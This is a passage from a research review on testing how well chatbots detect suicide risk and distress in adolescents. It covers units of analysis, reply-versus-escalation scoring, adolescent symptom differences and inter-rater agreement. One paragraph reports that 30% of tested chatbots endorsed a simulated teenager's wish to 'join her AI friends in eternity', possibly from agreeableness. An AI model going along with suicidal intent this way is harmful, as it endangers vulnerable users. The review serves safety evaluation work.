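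Most chatbot tests use fictional teenagers, so researchers can't follow up to see what happened to them. These tests can show only whether a chatbot detected a state expressed in the text, and researchers should not claim more than that. Labels such as "high risk" obscure this limit because they sound like predictions. "States a plan" is a better label because clinicians can check it against the conversation.

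### Messages, conversations, accounts and people

The same result can count as a failure or a success depending on whether detection is measured by message, conversation, account or person. Suppose a 15-year-old girl writes ten messages containing crisis signals in one week, eight in one chat and two in another, and a classifier flags one message in the first chat. It has detected 10% of the messages, 50% of the conversations and 100% of the accounts. But if her brother uses the same account, nobody can tell from the flag which of them needs help, so the system may have failed to identify the person.

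A conversation can signal a crisis even when no single message does. A teenager might mention sleeping badly, then giving away a favorite guitar, then feeling that friends would hardly notice an absence. A test that scores each message separately might label none of these as positive and so record no miss, but a clinician who read the whole conversation would probably ask about suicide. Teenagers often disclose distress indirectly like this. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test in which the company Mpathic used 300 clinician-designed role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

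False alarms also accumulate when the unit of analysis is larger than a single message. If a classifier has a specificity of 99% on ordinary messages and its errors are independent, an account with 100 ordinary messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

It usually makes sense to assess detection for the unit on which the product acts. That unit is the person when the product alerts a parent, and the conversation so far when it writes its next reply.

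### Recognition, response and escalation

A chatbot product's recognition of risk, its response and its escalation to a human are separate index tests. Recognition means that some part of the system registers the risk, for example when a classifier's score crosses a threshold. Response is what the chatbot then writes, such as a question about safety, words of support or a referral. Escalation means that a human other than the user learns of the risk.

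Outside testers can read a chatbot's replies but usually cannot see a classifier's scores. To test escalation, they need access to whoever should receive the alert, such as a parent with a linked account. Developers have tried relatively little escalation. Some sent urgent cases to their own reviewers, but as of February 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that reported self-harm to the police or connected users directly with human support.

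Advice to seek professional help is easily mistaken for escalation, but if the teenager closes the chat window, no human knows about the crisis. In a study of simulated teenagers described in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster and colleagues scored referral to resources separately from recognizing the need to involve a professional. This distinction is useful, but both scores assess only the chatbot's reply.

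### What a reply reveals about recognition

Many tests score only the chatbot's reply and treat a good one as proof of recognition. Zuromski and colleagues argue that studies of responses are also evidence about detection, because a chatbot cannot respond appropriately to suicide risk that it has not recognized. This is true if "appropriately" means that the risk prompted the reply, but testers see only the words, and a chatbot can produce the right words for other reasons.

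A chatbot that adds a hotline to every sad message would give the same reply to a teenager in crisis and to one who had lost a football match. To check for this, a tester could write pairs of conversations that differ only in the crisis signal and compare the replies. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which chatbots sometimes showed crisis resources in lower-risk scenarios and omitted them in more obvious cases of high risk, so a hotline number from one of these chatbots is weak evidence that it recognized a crisis.

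A bad reply doesn't prove that a chatbot failed to recognize a crisis. In one study, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Zuromski and colleagues, who reviewed the study, suggest that those chatbots missed the euphemism. That seems likely, but a companion chatbot built to be agreeable might also detect the meaning and go along with it. Better detection would help only if the chatbot had missed the meaning.

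Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, show that parts of a reply can change in opposite directions. They tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source language model, with 43 therapists and trainees who played fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, in one of five randomly ordered sequences. After each reply, the participant marked whether it named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. Participants rated 829 replies in total.

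Nearly all the replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, whichever risk factor the client had mentioned, so these two behaviors are almost no evidence of what the model had detected. The model gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited further conversation in 14%.

As the disclosures accumulated, the odds that OLMo-2 acknowledged the risk in a reply rose by 62% about every two turns, while its invitations to continue became rarer. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. A tester who used invitations to measure detection would conclude that OLMo-2 detected risk less often as the evidence mounted. The acknowledgments suggest that it detected risk more often but invited the person to continue less often. Judd and colleagues worry that a person in distress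 could experience this withdrawal as rejection.

The study also shows that pooling results across types of crisis signal can hide large differences in detection. On the first turn, the model acknowledged risk in an estimated 85% of replies to messages about past self-injury but only 27% of replies to messages about past suicidal ideation.

OLMo-2 might, however, issue fewer invitations in any long conversation, whatever the topic. The number of risk factors rose with the length of the conversation, and there were no long neutral conversations for comparison. Most of the messages described a person's history, which makes this a poor test of whether the model detects current suicidal thoughts. The test also covered only one model, roughly comparable to the now outdated GPT-4o mini. But better-known models had a similar weakness in 2025. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Santos and colleagues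 compared six, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that few consistently kept the conversation open.

### Recognition without a full referral

In October 2026, Nix reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). The research behind the article appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which the company Scale AI released the same month with the same main finding.

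Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, 209 of them with users under 18. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist of what a good reply should contain, and the clinician then heavily revised it. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times on every conversation, and three of those models judged all the replies by majority vote. In multi-turn conversations, they judged only the final reply.

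The models met every recognition item on the checklist in 36,337 runs. In 12,824 of these, or 35.3%, the reply missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service. Even the best model did so in 15.9% of the runs where it recognized the crisis.

Chatbots rarely left users without a route to human help, though TIME's summary could give the impression that this was common. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that 94.5% offered some route. The referral was usually generic or incomplete, or had appeared in an earlier reply but not in the last one. The other 5.5% offered no route, which would be about 2% of all the runs with full recognition.

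The claim that chatbots are good at spotting distress also needs qualification. The median model met 82.5% of the recognition items by weight, but the 36,337 runs with full recognition were only about 68% of the runs that had both kinds of item. Because every conversation portrayed someone in distress, the test doesn't measure how often a model would mistakenly see a crisis in an ordinary chat.

Clinicians also agreed least on recognition. When three clinicians rated a sample of replies, their agreement was 75.1% on recognition items and 89.5% on resources. The instructions didn't specify whether a reply must name the danger or may simply act on it. If a chatbot immediately asks whether someone is safe and gives the right phone number, clinicians might disagree about whether it recognized the danger.

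Some of the missing referrals may reflect a different standard of care. Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply next to one that met the missed item and asked which was better to send. The models usually chose their own, even though they could generally identify the reply that met the item once told what the item was. The experiment could not determine which standard is clinically right.

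Claude Fable 5, on the server that Rein and colleagues used, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of runs. The rate was 34.2% in runs in a category of escalating distress but only 0.8% in those about suicide planning. A filter was apparently responding more to agitation than to suicidal danger, although the researchers could not tell whether it belonged to the model's developer or to the server. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored these empty replies as successes.

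### Hard cases

A message is a crisis signal if a clinician would ask about it, even if the clinician does not believe the writer is suicidal. This definition makes several awkward cases easier to label, though clinicians will still disagree about some of them.

A teenager's dark joke can be an ordinary complaint or a crisis signal. "This exam is going to kill me lol" is an ordinary complaint, and a chatbot that responds with a hotline has raised a false alarm. "Everyone would have a better time without me lol" may be a crisis signal, because feeling like a burden is a recognized sign of suicidal thinking and the teenager may be joking to test the reaction. A short question about how the teenager is doing would count as a good response to the second joke. A test needs both kinds of joke, because a chatbot that treats all jokes alike could still handle one kind correctly.

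A teenager who writes "my friend says she wants to die" has given a crisis signal about someone else. The chatbot should take the friend's danger seriously and help the writer involve an adult. It might also ask how the writer is coping, because the worry is a burden and the "friend" is sometimes the writer. A tester should therefore record both the friend and the writer as possible cases. An automatic alert to the writer's parents could count as a successful escalation for that account even if it identifies the wrong child.

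A grim poem is harder to label because the same lines could be homework or a disclosure. Clinicians might see no signal if the teenager asks for help with the meter, but they almost certainly would if the next message is "i wrote this about tonight". Testers therefore have to label the conversation rather than the poem, and the label can change as the conversation continues. In uncertain cases, asking whether the poem is personal does little harm, whereas alerting a parent could damage the teenager's trust. Testers should count unnecessary questions (false alarms in the response) separately from unnecessary alerts (false alarms in escalation).

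A student's request for help with an essay on why Romeo and Juliet die should be a clear non-case. The student needs an answer about the play, and a refusal would be a false positive even if it looks cautious. If the student later writes "honestly i get why they did it", the chatbot should ask about it. The earlier messages remain non-cases, and the tester shouldn't mark the chatbot down for having discussed the play.

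A teenager may write "i want to kill myself" and, after the chatbot responds with a hotline number, add "omg i was joking". The first message was a crisis signal when the chatbot had to act, so flagging it was correct. The retraction may be true, or it may be a reaction to the hotline number, since fear of being hospitalized leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts. A good reply could accept the explanation without scolding and still leave room to talk. A tester who scores only the final reply would judge how the chatbot handled the retraction but not whether it detected the disclosure.

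## How distress in adolescents differs from distress in adults

A chatbot that recognizes distress in adults could miss it in teenagers if teenagers have different symptoms or describe the same symptoms differently. The evidence that their symptoms differ is fairly weak. There is better evidence that many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts and that many joke about suicide, but much of what testers assume about teenage language comes from adults' impressions.

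### Irritability and other symptoms

Under the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), American psychiatry's standard handbook, clinicians can count irritable mood in place of low mood when diagnosing depression in minors, but not in adults. A 15-year-old who has snapped at everyone for weeks, sleeps badly and has no energy might therefore qualify for the diagnosis without feeling sad.

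Depression with irritability but no low mood seems to be rare in adolescents. *Irritable Mood as a Symptom of Depression in Youth* (Stringaris, Maughan and colleagues, 2013) used data from repeated interviews with 1,420 young people in North Carolina and their parents. Of these young people, 140 met the criteria for depression between the ages of 9 and 16. Low mood without irritability accounted for 58.7% of cases, both moods together for 35.6%, and irritability alone for only 5.7%. Stringaris and colleagues conclude that irritability should not be a core criterion for depression in young people.

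Irritability does not distinguish adolescent depression from adult depression. *Irritable mood and the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* reports irritability in 38% to 55% of depressed youth and in at least as large a share of depressed adults. The DSM's rule that irritable mood can replace depressed mood when diagnosing minors is therefore poor evidence that depressed teenagers are more irritable than depressed adults.

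Irritability could still matter for detection, because a system that looks only for sadness might miss more boys than girls. Most of the depressed boys in the North Carolina study had both low mood and irritability, while most of the depressed girls had low mood alone. The irritable group had about as many other depressive symptoms as the rest and did not differ in suicidality, so there is no reason to treat irritable depressed teenagers as less ill. But interviewers counted a symptom if either the parent or the child reported it, so parents may have reported some irritability that the teenager never mentioned. In those cases, a chatbot would have nothing to detect.

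Apart from irritability, depressive symptoms look similar in boys and girls. *Gender differences in adolescent depression* (2005) compared the two sexes in a sample of 383 outpatients aged 11 to 20 and found that most symptoms were about as common and as severe in both.

Researchers who compare adolescents with adults symptom by symptom tend to find that they differ in physical complaints. According to *The relationship between sleep and depression and bipolar disorder in children*, adolescents may more often report low energy, changes in appetite or weight, and trouble sleeping, while adults report more loss of pleasure and more difficulty concentrating.

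The size of these differences is uncertain. *Shared and unique alterations of large-scale network connectivity*, a brain-imaging study, included 46 depressed adolescents and 35 adults whose depression had begun in adulthood. Their average total scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, were almost identical (21.3 and 21.5). The adolescents scored moderately higher on anxiety and physical complaints (5.9 against 4.6, or about 0.6 standard deviations) and far higher on slowing of thought and movement (12.0 against 6.9). But the adolescents' five subscores add up to more than their total, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

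*Differentiation between depressive disorder and insomnia disorder with depressive symptoms* also points to physical symptoms. In adolescents, appetite changes, dizziness and sleep problems helped a machine-learning model distinguish depression from insomnia, and loss of interest was not prominent. This evidence is indirect because a symptom can distinguish two disorders well without being especially common in either.

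These studies suggest that the symptoms of depression in adolescents and adults overlap a great deal. A chatbot should ask about mood when a teenager or an adult complains of headaches, tiredness and skipped meals.

### How suicidal thoughts come and go

Suicidal thoughts can change within hours. Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026), in *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, gave study phones to 51 psychiatric inpatients aged 12 to 18 and asked them to rate their current thoughts seven times a day for a week. Differences between patients accounted for 58% of the variation in the ratings, and changes within the same patient from one prompt to another accounted for the other 42%. Some of that 42% must be noise, since people don't use a rating scale identically each time.

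Ratings typically moved by about 2.9 points between one prompt and the next on a scale from 4 to 20. On the separate scales for passive and active thoughts, which ran from 2 to 10, ratings jumped by more than 2 points at 16% and 13% of measurements respectively. Some patients' ratings hardly changed all week, while others' varied widely.

Active thoughts were stronger in the evening than earlier in the day, but the prompts stopped at 9 p.m. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) recorded what teenagers typed at all hours and found that the share of entries about suicide was highest between midnight and 6 a.m. (*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*). If a tester labels a teenager from a morning interview, the label may be wrong for a chat late that night.

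Researchers often assume that these swings are larger in adolescents than in adults. Großmann and colleagues had no adults for comparison and excluded patients at acute risk, so their study cannot show whether this is true. *Don't Miss the Moment* reviews 23 studies, not limited to adolescents, in which suicidal thoughts also varied substantially. Rapid change is a reason to put a date on every label, whatever the user's age.

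Young psychiatric patients who show suicidal behavior usually also engage in NSSI, but many engage in NSSI without suicidal behavior. *Prevalence and clinical correlates of self-harm and suicidality during admission of children* reports that 64 children in an inpatient unit injured themselves during their stay. Of these, 15 also engaged in a suicidal act, and no other children did. The proportions may be quite different among teenagers who are not in psychiatric care. Still, they suggest that a chatbot should respond to a disclosure of self-injury by asking about suicidal thoughts.

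### What parents know

Parents are often unaware of their children's suicidal thoughts. According to *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, about 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-injurious thoughts or behavior say they have never told a parent, and they confide in friends more often than in adults. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts, and 27% of those who had attempted suicide, had told no one.

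Young people who see a mental health professional don't always disclose suicidal thoughts. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. *Characterizing Silence* reports that 39% had never told the professional about those thoughts. Disclosure was more common among the 100 adolescent inpatients in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024), where 75% had told someone about suicidal thoughts and 84% about an attempt. This is perhaps because telling someone is one of the ways teenagers come to be hospitalized.

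Parents and adolescents also often disagree about whether the adolescent has had suicidal thoughts. Jones, Boyd and colleagues, in *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, compared separate accounts from 5,137 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and, in nearly every case, a parent. Half of the parents whose child reported thoughts of suicide did not know about them. Among adolescents whose parents reported such thoughts, 48% denied ever having had them. Agreement, measured by kappa, was moderate for thoughts of killing oneself (0.47) and low for thoughts of death or dying (0.17). Some adolescents may have forgotten earlier thoughts, since the questions covered their whole lives, and some parents may have misread a remark.

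A test's apparent accuracy depends on whose answers are used as the reference standard. *Depression and suicidal behavior in adolescents* compared the answers of 34 adolescents and their parents to the same question about suicidality. With the adolescents' answers as the standard, the parents' answers had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 82%. When the same answers were analyzed with the parents' as the standard, the adolescents' answers had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 47%. A chatbot scored against parents' reports could look overcautious because it detected something the parents didn't know.

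### What teenagers type

It is plausible that teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually, as testers commonly assume, but the evidence for this in chatbot conversations is partly circular. Zuromski and colleagues describe such disclosure as characteristic of adolescents and cite evaluations in which adults wrote the scenarios to unfold that way. None of the evaluations they reviewed used real conversations between young people and chatbots.

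In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) show how adults' impressions of young people can influence a test. They based their prompts on the literature and their own experience of working with young people. They aimed for a relaxed tone and some ambiguity, and had the user ask on behalf of a friend. But the opening prompt said outright that the friend was suicidal and had attempted suicide before. A chatbot could handle that prompt easily and still miss a teenager who never uses the word "suicidal".

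Few studies have examined real adolescent text, and none of those described here involved chatbots. The most detailed is by Bloom and colleagues, who used an app that recorded typing on participants' phones. They collected more than six million entries from two groups of 13- to 18-year-olds at elevated risk of suicide. In one group, a list of suicide-related words and phrases flagged 8,247 entries. Trained staff read them all and judged that 4,399 were about suicide.

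In an estimated 14.5% of those suicide-related entries, the writer sincerely described their own current, active suicidal thoughts or behavior. Another 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kms" means "kill myself"). The rest included passive thoughts, past events, worry about friends, insults and references to films.

Adolescents who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behavior wrote jokes about suicide roughly as often as those who had not (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.64). They were more likely to write sincerely about current active suicidal thoughts or behavior (odds ratio 3.27, 1.63 to 6.55). A joke about suicide is therefore weak evidence that a teenager is at risk, but it does not suggest that the teenager is safe.

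GPT-4o mini had trouble telling jokes from sincere statements. When Bloom and colleagues asked it to pick out sincere, current statements about the writer, it found 65% of them, and only 34% of its selections were correct. That model is now old, and newer ones may do much better. Clinicians who read the entries also said that, without more context, they had difficulty telling true suicidal intent from a bid for attention. The 14.5% figure therefore also depends on adults' impressions, although these adults were at least reading what teenagers had written.

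The percentages cover explicit language only, because staff categorized only the entries that the word list flagged. In a separate check on 171,468 entries that people had labeled, the list missed 14% of those about suicide. Some of the missed entries referred to an earlier attempt without using an obviously suicidal word, so only someone who knew the writer's history would have understood them.

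*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the best direct evidence of risk that emerges in pieces. The study examined the phone text of five adolescents in the weeks before each was hospitalized in a suicidal crisis. In four of the five, suicide-related language and negative sentiment rose above their own average in the last ten days before hospitalization. Both also rose at other times, when no hospitalization followed.

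Two clinicians read the final ten days of entries and noticed quarrels, rejection by friends and trouble at school that the software mostly missed. The software analyzed each entry separately, so if a teenager typed "I went to school" and then "I hated it", it could not connect the dislike with school. Five cases are too few to show how common gradual disclosure is. The clinicians also knew that each record ended in a hospitalization, which may have made the warning signs easier to see.

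Serious distress may not sound dramatic. Van Wyk and Gibson (2022), in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, studied 125 text conversations between suicidal young people and a New Zealand helpline. The young people described feeling suicidal as a normal part of their lives and as a way of coping. A chatbot that relies on signs of alarm could miss such matter-of-fact remarks.

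Adolescents can also disclose distress by asking a practical question. *Depression in the COVID-19 endemic era* compared online posts about depression by 199 South Korean adolescents and 170 adults. The adolescents' largest topic, at 59% of their text, was how to get a test, diagnosis or treatment, and it included terms such as "legal guardian" and "medical bill". The adults' largest topic, at 26%, was difficulty with daily life combined with an interest in treatment. A 14-year-old who asks whether a clinic will tell her parents may be disclosing a problem, even if she never describes a symptom.

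Slang and emoji also make adolescents' distress harder to detect. Bloom and colleagues had to adapt earlier word lists from crisis and telehealth services before the lists worked well on text from teenagers' phones. They note that young people who know about monitoring change their wording to avoid it, and they recommend updating the lists regularly. They did not measure how fast a list goes out of date, so the common claim that teenage slang changes too quickly for any detector to follow remains unproven.

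### When the same words indicate different severity

Psychologists have a formal way of asking whether a test means the same thing in two groups. A test has measurement invariance if people with equally severe distress get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. A single item that breaks this rule shows differential item functioning (DIF). In symbols, an item is free of DIF when

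P(answer | severity, group) = P(answer | severity).

Once the severity of a person's distress is known, knowing whether they are 15 or 45 should not help predict their answer to a screening item. For a chatbot, the item could be a phrase such as "kill me" or a classifier's score for a whole message.

A common model for checking this treats each item score as

score = intercept + loading × severity + error.

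An item's loading is how much its score rises as distress gets worse, and its intercept is its score at a baseline level of distress. Researchers check in order that the same items belong together in adolescents and adults, that the loadings match, and that the intercepts match. If the loadings differ, the item's score rises more steeply with distress in one group. If only the intercepts differ, one group scores higher at every level of distress, as would happen if teenagers exaggerated more than adults whether or not they were suicidal. A single threshold is fair to both groups only if the loadings and intercepts both match. The slightly higher cutoff for adolescents on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is a simple adjustment for a mismatch.

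A difference in average scores does not prove DIF. The adolescents who scored higher for physical complaints on the Hamilton scale may really have had more of them. To show DIF, researchers have to compare people whose distress is equally severe, which requires another measure of severity.

Suppose a developer tunes a classifier on adults until it flags 85% of conversations that contain a crisis signal and 5% of those that don't. The developer then runs it, at the same threshold, on 1,000 conversations with teenagers. (All these numbers are invented.)

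| Teenagers' conversations | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis signal, written mainly as sadness | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Crisis signal, written mainly as irritability | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| No signal, ordinary wording | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| No signal, exaggerated talk of dying | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The classifier now flags 63 of the 100 conversations with a crisis signal, so its sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 63%. It also flags 110 of the 900 others, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12%. Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems, because lowering it would find more of the irritable teenagers but also flag more of the jokes. The developer would have to retrain the classifier on teenagers' conversations so that it gives more weight to irritability and less to casual talk of dying.

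The drop in sensitivity depends heavily on the 40 conversations in which teenagers express irritability instead of sadness. If irritability replaced sadness as rarely as it did in the North Carolina study, there would be about 6 such conversations, and sensitivity would be 82%. For the larger drop to occur, many teenagers who feel both sad and irritable would have to write only about the irritability. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

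### Evidence on particular groups

There are few data on how detection accuracy varies among adolescents, and much of what exists concerns how common distress is in a group. The closest evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, whose word list flagged more suicide-related language from girls, sexual and gender minority participants, White participants and younger adolescents. They could not say whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or whether the list was biased. To find out, they would need to check the list against human readers' labels and compare its errors across groups.

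Age is difficult to separate from illness. Every word list Bloom and colleagues tried performed worse in a group aged 8 to 16 than in the high-risk teenagers. But the younger group was also less ill, and only 34 of its 54,221 entries were about suicide, so even a few false alarms could outnumber the true cases. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a detector would do worse for a typical 13-year-old than for a typical 17-year-old.

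*Prevalence and correlates of suicidal ideation and suicide attempts in preadolescent children* found higher odds of suicidal thoughts and attempts among sexual minority children in a study of 11,875 American 9- and 10-year-olds. Even if the miss rate is the same for all groups, a sexual minority child is therefore more likely to be a missed case, but the finding doesn't show that the miss rate is higher for this group.

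The evidence on ethnicity mostly concerns agreement between parents and children. *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth* found a kappa of 0.43 for thoughts of killing oneself, close to the 0.47 that Jones and colleagues found in their larger, more mixed sample. In 8.3% of the Latinx families, the young person reported such thoughts but the caregiver did not, and in 5.0% both did. Caregivers were therefore unaware of about 62% of the cases that young people disclosed.

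The word list in the phone study contained only English terms, and a direct translation would miss local slang. *Exploring the Suicide Mechanism Path of High-Suicide-Risk Adolescents*, which analyzed posts on the Chinese platform Weibo, found fewer expressions of hopelessness among adolescents at later stages of suicidality, and suggests that more poetic wording or emotional numbness may explain this. If this pattern is real, a detector that treats more hopeless language as a sign of greater danger would underestimate the danger to some of the adolescents most at risk.

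There is little evidence about distress in autistic adolescents. In *Caregiver-reported sleep problems and suicidality in autistic youth*, 33 of 57 caregivers said the young person had ever had suicidal thoughts, and 26 reported non-suicidal self-injury. The true figures could be higher, since parents are often unaware of these problems. The survey doesn't cover how autistic teenagers phrase distress or whether chatbots understand them.

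### What a test set must contain

Conversations in a test set should show depression as irritability, tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite as well as sadness. The set should also include some ordinary bad moods as non-cases, or a chatbot could score well by treating every angry teenager as depressed. Self-injury should appear both with and without suicidal thoughts.

The test set should pair jokes with sincere statements that use the same words, such as "missed the bus kms" ("kill myself") and "thinking about kms". Teenagers at risk joke too, so some conversations should start with a joke and turn serious later. Others should spread signs of risk over several messages, state them flatly, or hide them in a practical question about getting help.

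Test conversations should use teenagers' own wording wherever possible, and testers should record its date so that they can replace slang as it ages. If adults wrote a conversation, testers should disclose this in their report. A parent's lack of concern or a single denial by the teenager should not be enough to classify a conversation as a non-case.

Finally, each group needs enough true cases to support a separate result. Measuring a sensitivity near 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 true cases. A set with 60 in total can give a reasonable estimate for teenagers overall, but if only six involve 13-year-olds, there are too few to give a useful estimate for that age.

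## Who decides whether a conversation showed a crisis

Evaluators must decide which conversations were true cases before they can calculate a chatbot's sensitivity. The decision is easy when an adolescent states a plan, but trained clinicians often disagree about vaguer messages. Errors in their labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

### Five reference standards

Testers could base the decision on any of five sources.

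| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's label on a transcript | Whether the text would lead a clinician to ask or act | What the writer felt but did not write |
| Risk level written into a fictional persona | What the test's designer intended | Whether the conversation conveyed it |
| Questionnaire completed by the user | What the user was willing to report that day | Whether the user told the chatbot any of it |
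| Structured interview with the user | The user's state, clarified by follow-up questions | Anything the user conceals, or the user's state at the hour of the chat |
| Later outcomes | Whether an attempt or a death followed | Whether the user was in crisis at the time |

The first two standards describe a text and the other three describe a person, so the two kinds can lead to opposite verdicts on the same chat when a teenager at risk writes only about homework. The questionnaire is the right standard for a company that claims to find users at risk, and the transcript is right for one that claims only to recognize what users write.

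Unlike a questionnaire, an interviewer can ask what a vague answer meant. But interviews require trained staff, consent and a plan for acting on the answers. They should take place close in time to the chat, because suicidal thoughts can change within hours. Judging by later outcomes can also make a correct flag look like a false alarm. If a chatbot recognizes a crisis and the teenager gets help, the attempt that would have confirmed the case may never happen.

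Most published tests use one of the first two standards, neither of which requires real patients. The ChatGPT for Teens test, for example, uses the first, with labels from psychiatrists.

The persona's written risk level is the easiest standard to apply, since the tester knows it before the conversation starts, but the conversation may not match it. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated test in which one language model plays a user who may be suicidal, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of an early version of the test, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations from ten adult profiles, each with a written risk level from none to immediate. Clinicians who did not know those levels then rated the simulated users' risk.

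Clinicians' ratings of risk matched the level written in the simulated user's profile 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than the profile specified. A tester who relied on the profiles would therefore sometimes blame a chatbot for missing danger that the user had hardly expressed. Ratings of how openly the user disclosed matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, so a test of "reluctant" users may include many who are fairly frank.

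### Agreement beyond chance

If two clinicians label the same conversations independently, the percentage they agree on gives a first idea of how reliable the labels are. This percentage can be misleading when crises are rare. If each clinician labels 10 of 100 conversations as crises, but they have only 5 of these in common, they still agree on 90% of the conversations, because both labeled 85 as not showing a crisis.

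| | Clinician B: crisis | Clinician B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: crisis | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Clinician A: none | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 90 of the 100 conversations, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them marked as a crisis.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce. If both clinicians had picked their 10 conversations at random, they would both have said "crisis" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both "none" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

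kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Had each of them found 50 crises and still agreed on 90 conversations, the expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and for the table above it is 0.45. It works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It can also treat a disagreement between "low" and "high" risk as less serious than one between "none" and "imminent".

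The gap between raw agreement and agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is large in practice too. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology label 94 items from users' conversations with chatbots. The trainees agreed on 80 items (85%) about whether a crisis resource was needed, but kappa was 0.59. They agreed on the exact severity of 59 items (kappa 0.51).

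OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists helping to evaluate GPT-5 reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations. Agreement between them ranged from 71% to 77%, which OpenAI calls "fair" without mentioning a correction for chance. If these are raw percentages, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 with half of the replies good, and between 0.09 and 0.28 with 80% good. The clinicians were judging whether a reply was desirable, so the figures do not measure how often they would agree that a user was in crisis.

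Agreement was higher in the VERA-MH validation study. The six clinicians in the study all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. After training, three of them independently rated each of the 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it. They rated five aspects of the chatbot's behavior: whether it detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of its role. They rated each aspect as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

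Alpha across all 1,350 ratings was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), above the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues set as the minimum for reliable agreement. Clinicians still disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most extreme, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". This happened partly because failing a single item was enough for the worst rating.

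The 0.77 mostly reflects how the chatbots handled risk. Only 4 of the 270 ratings on detection recorded a failure to recognize risk, while 144 of the 270 ratings on asking about risk recorded a failure to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Belli and colleagues advise against using the detection rating alone to measure detection accuracy. The study is therefore good evidence that trained colleagues can agree about chatbots' replies, but weak evidence that they would identify the same crises in ordinary teenage chats.

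### What label errors do to a score

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 conversations are true crises, and the clinicians' labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The clinicians correctly label 90 of the true crises and miss 10. They also mislabel 45 of the other 900 conversations as crises.

| | Labeled crisis | Labeled none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True crisis | 90 | 10 | 100 |
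| No crisis | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 true crises. But the tester has only the clinicians' labels, which mark 135 conversations as crises, and the detector would flag 90 of those. Its apparent sensitivity would be 90 / 135, or 67%. The 45 apparent misses would be ordinary conversations that the clinicians mislabeled as crises, and the 10 apparent false alarms would be real crises that they overlooked.

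The perfect detector loses most of its score to the 5% of ordinary conversations mislabeled as crises, because ordinary conversations are so common. If the labels' specificity were 99%, only 9 ordinary conversations would be mislabeled, and the detector would score 91%. If half of the 1,000 conversations were true crises, it would score 95% even with the labels' original error rates.

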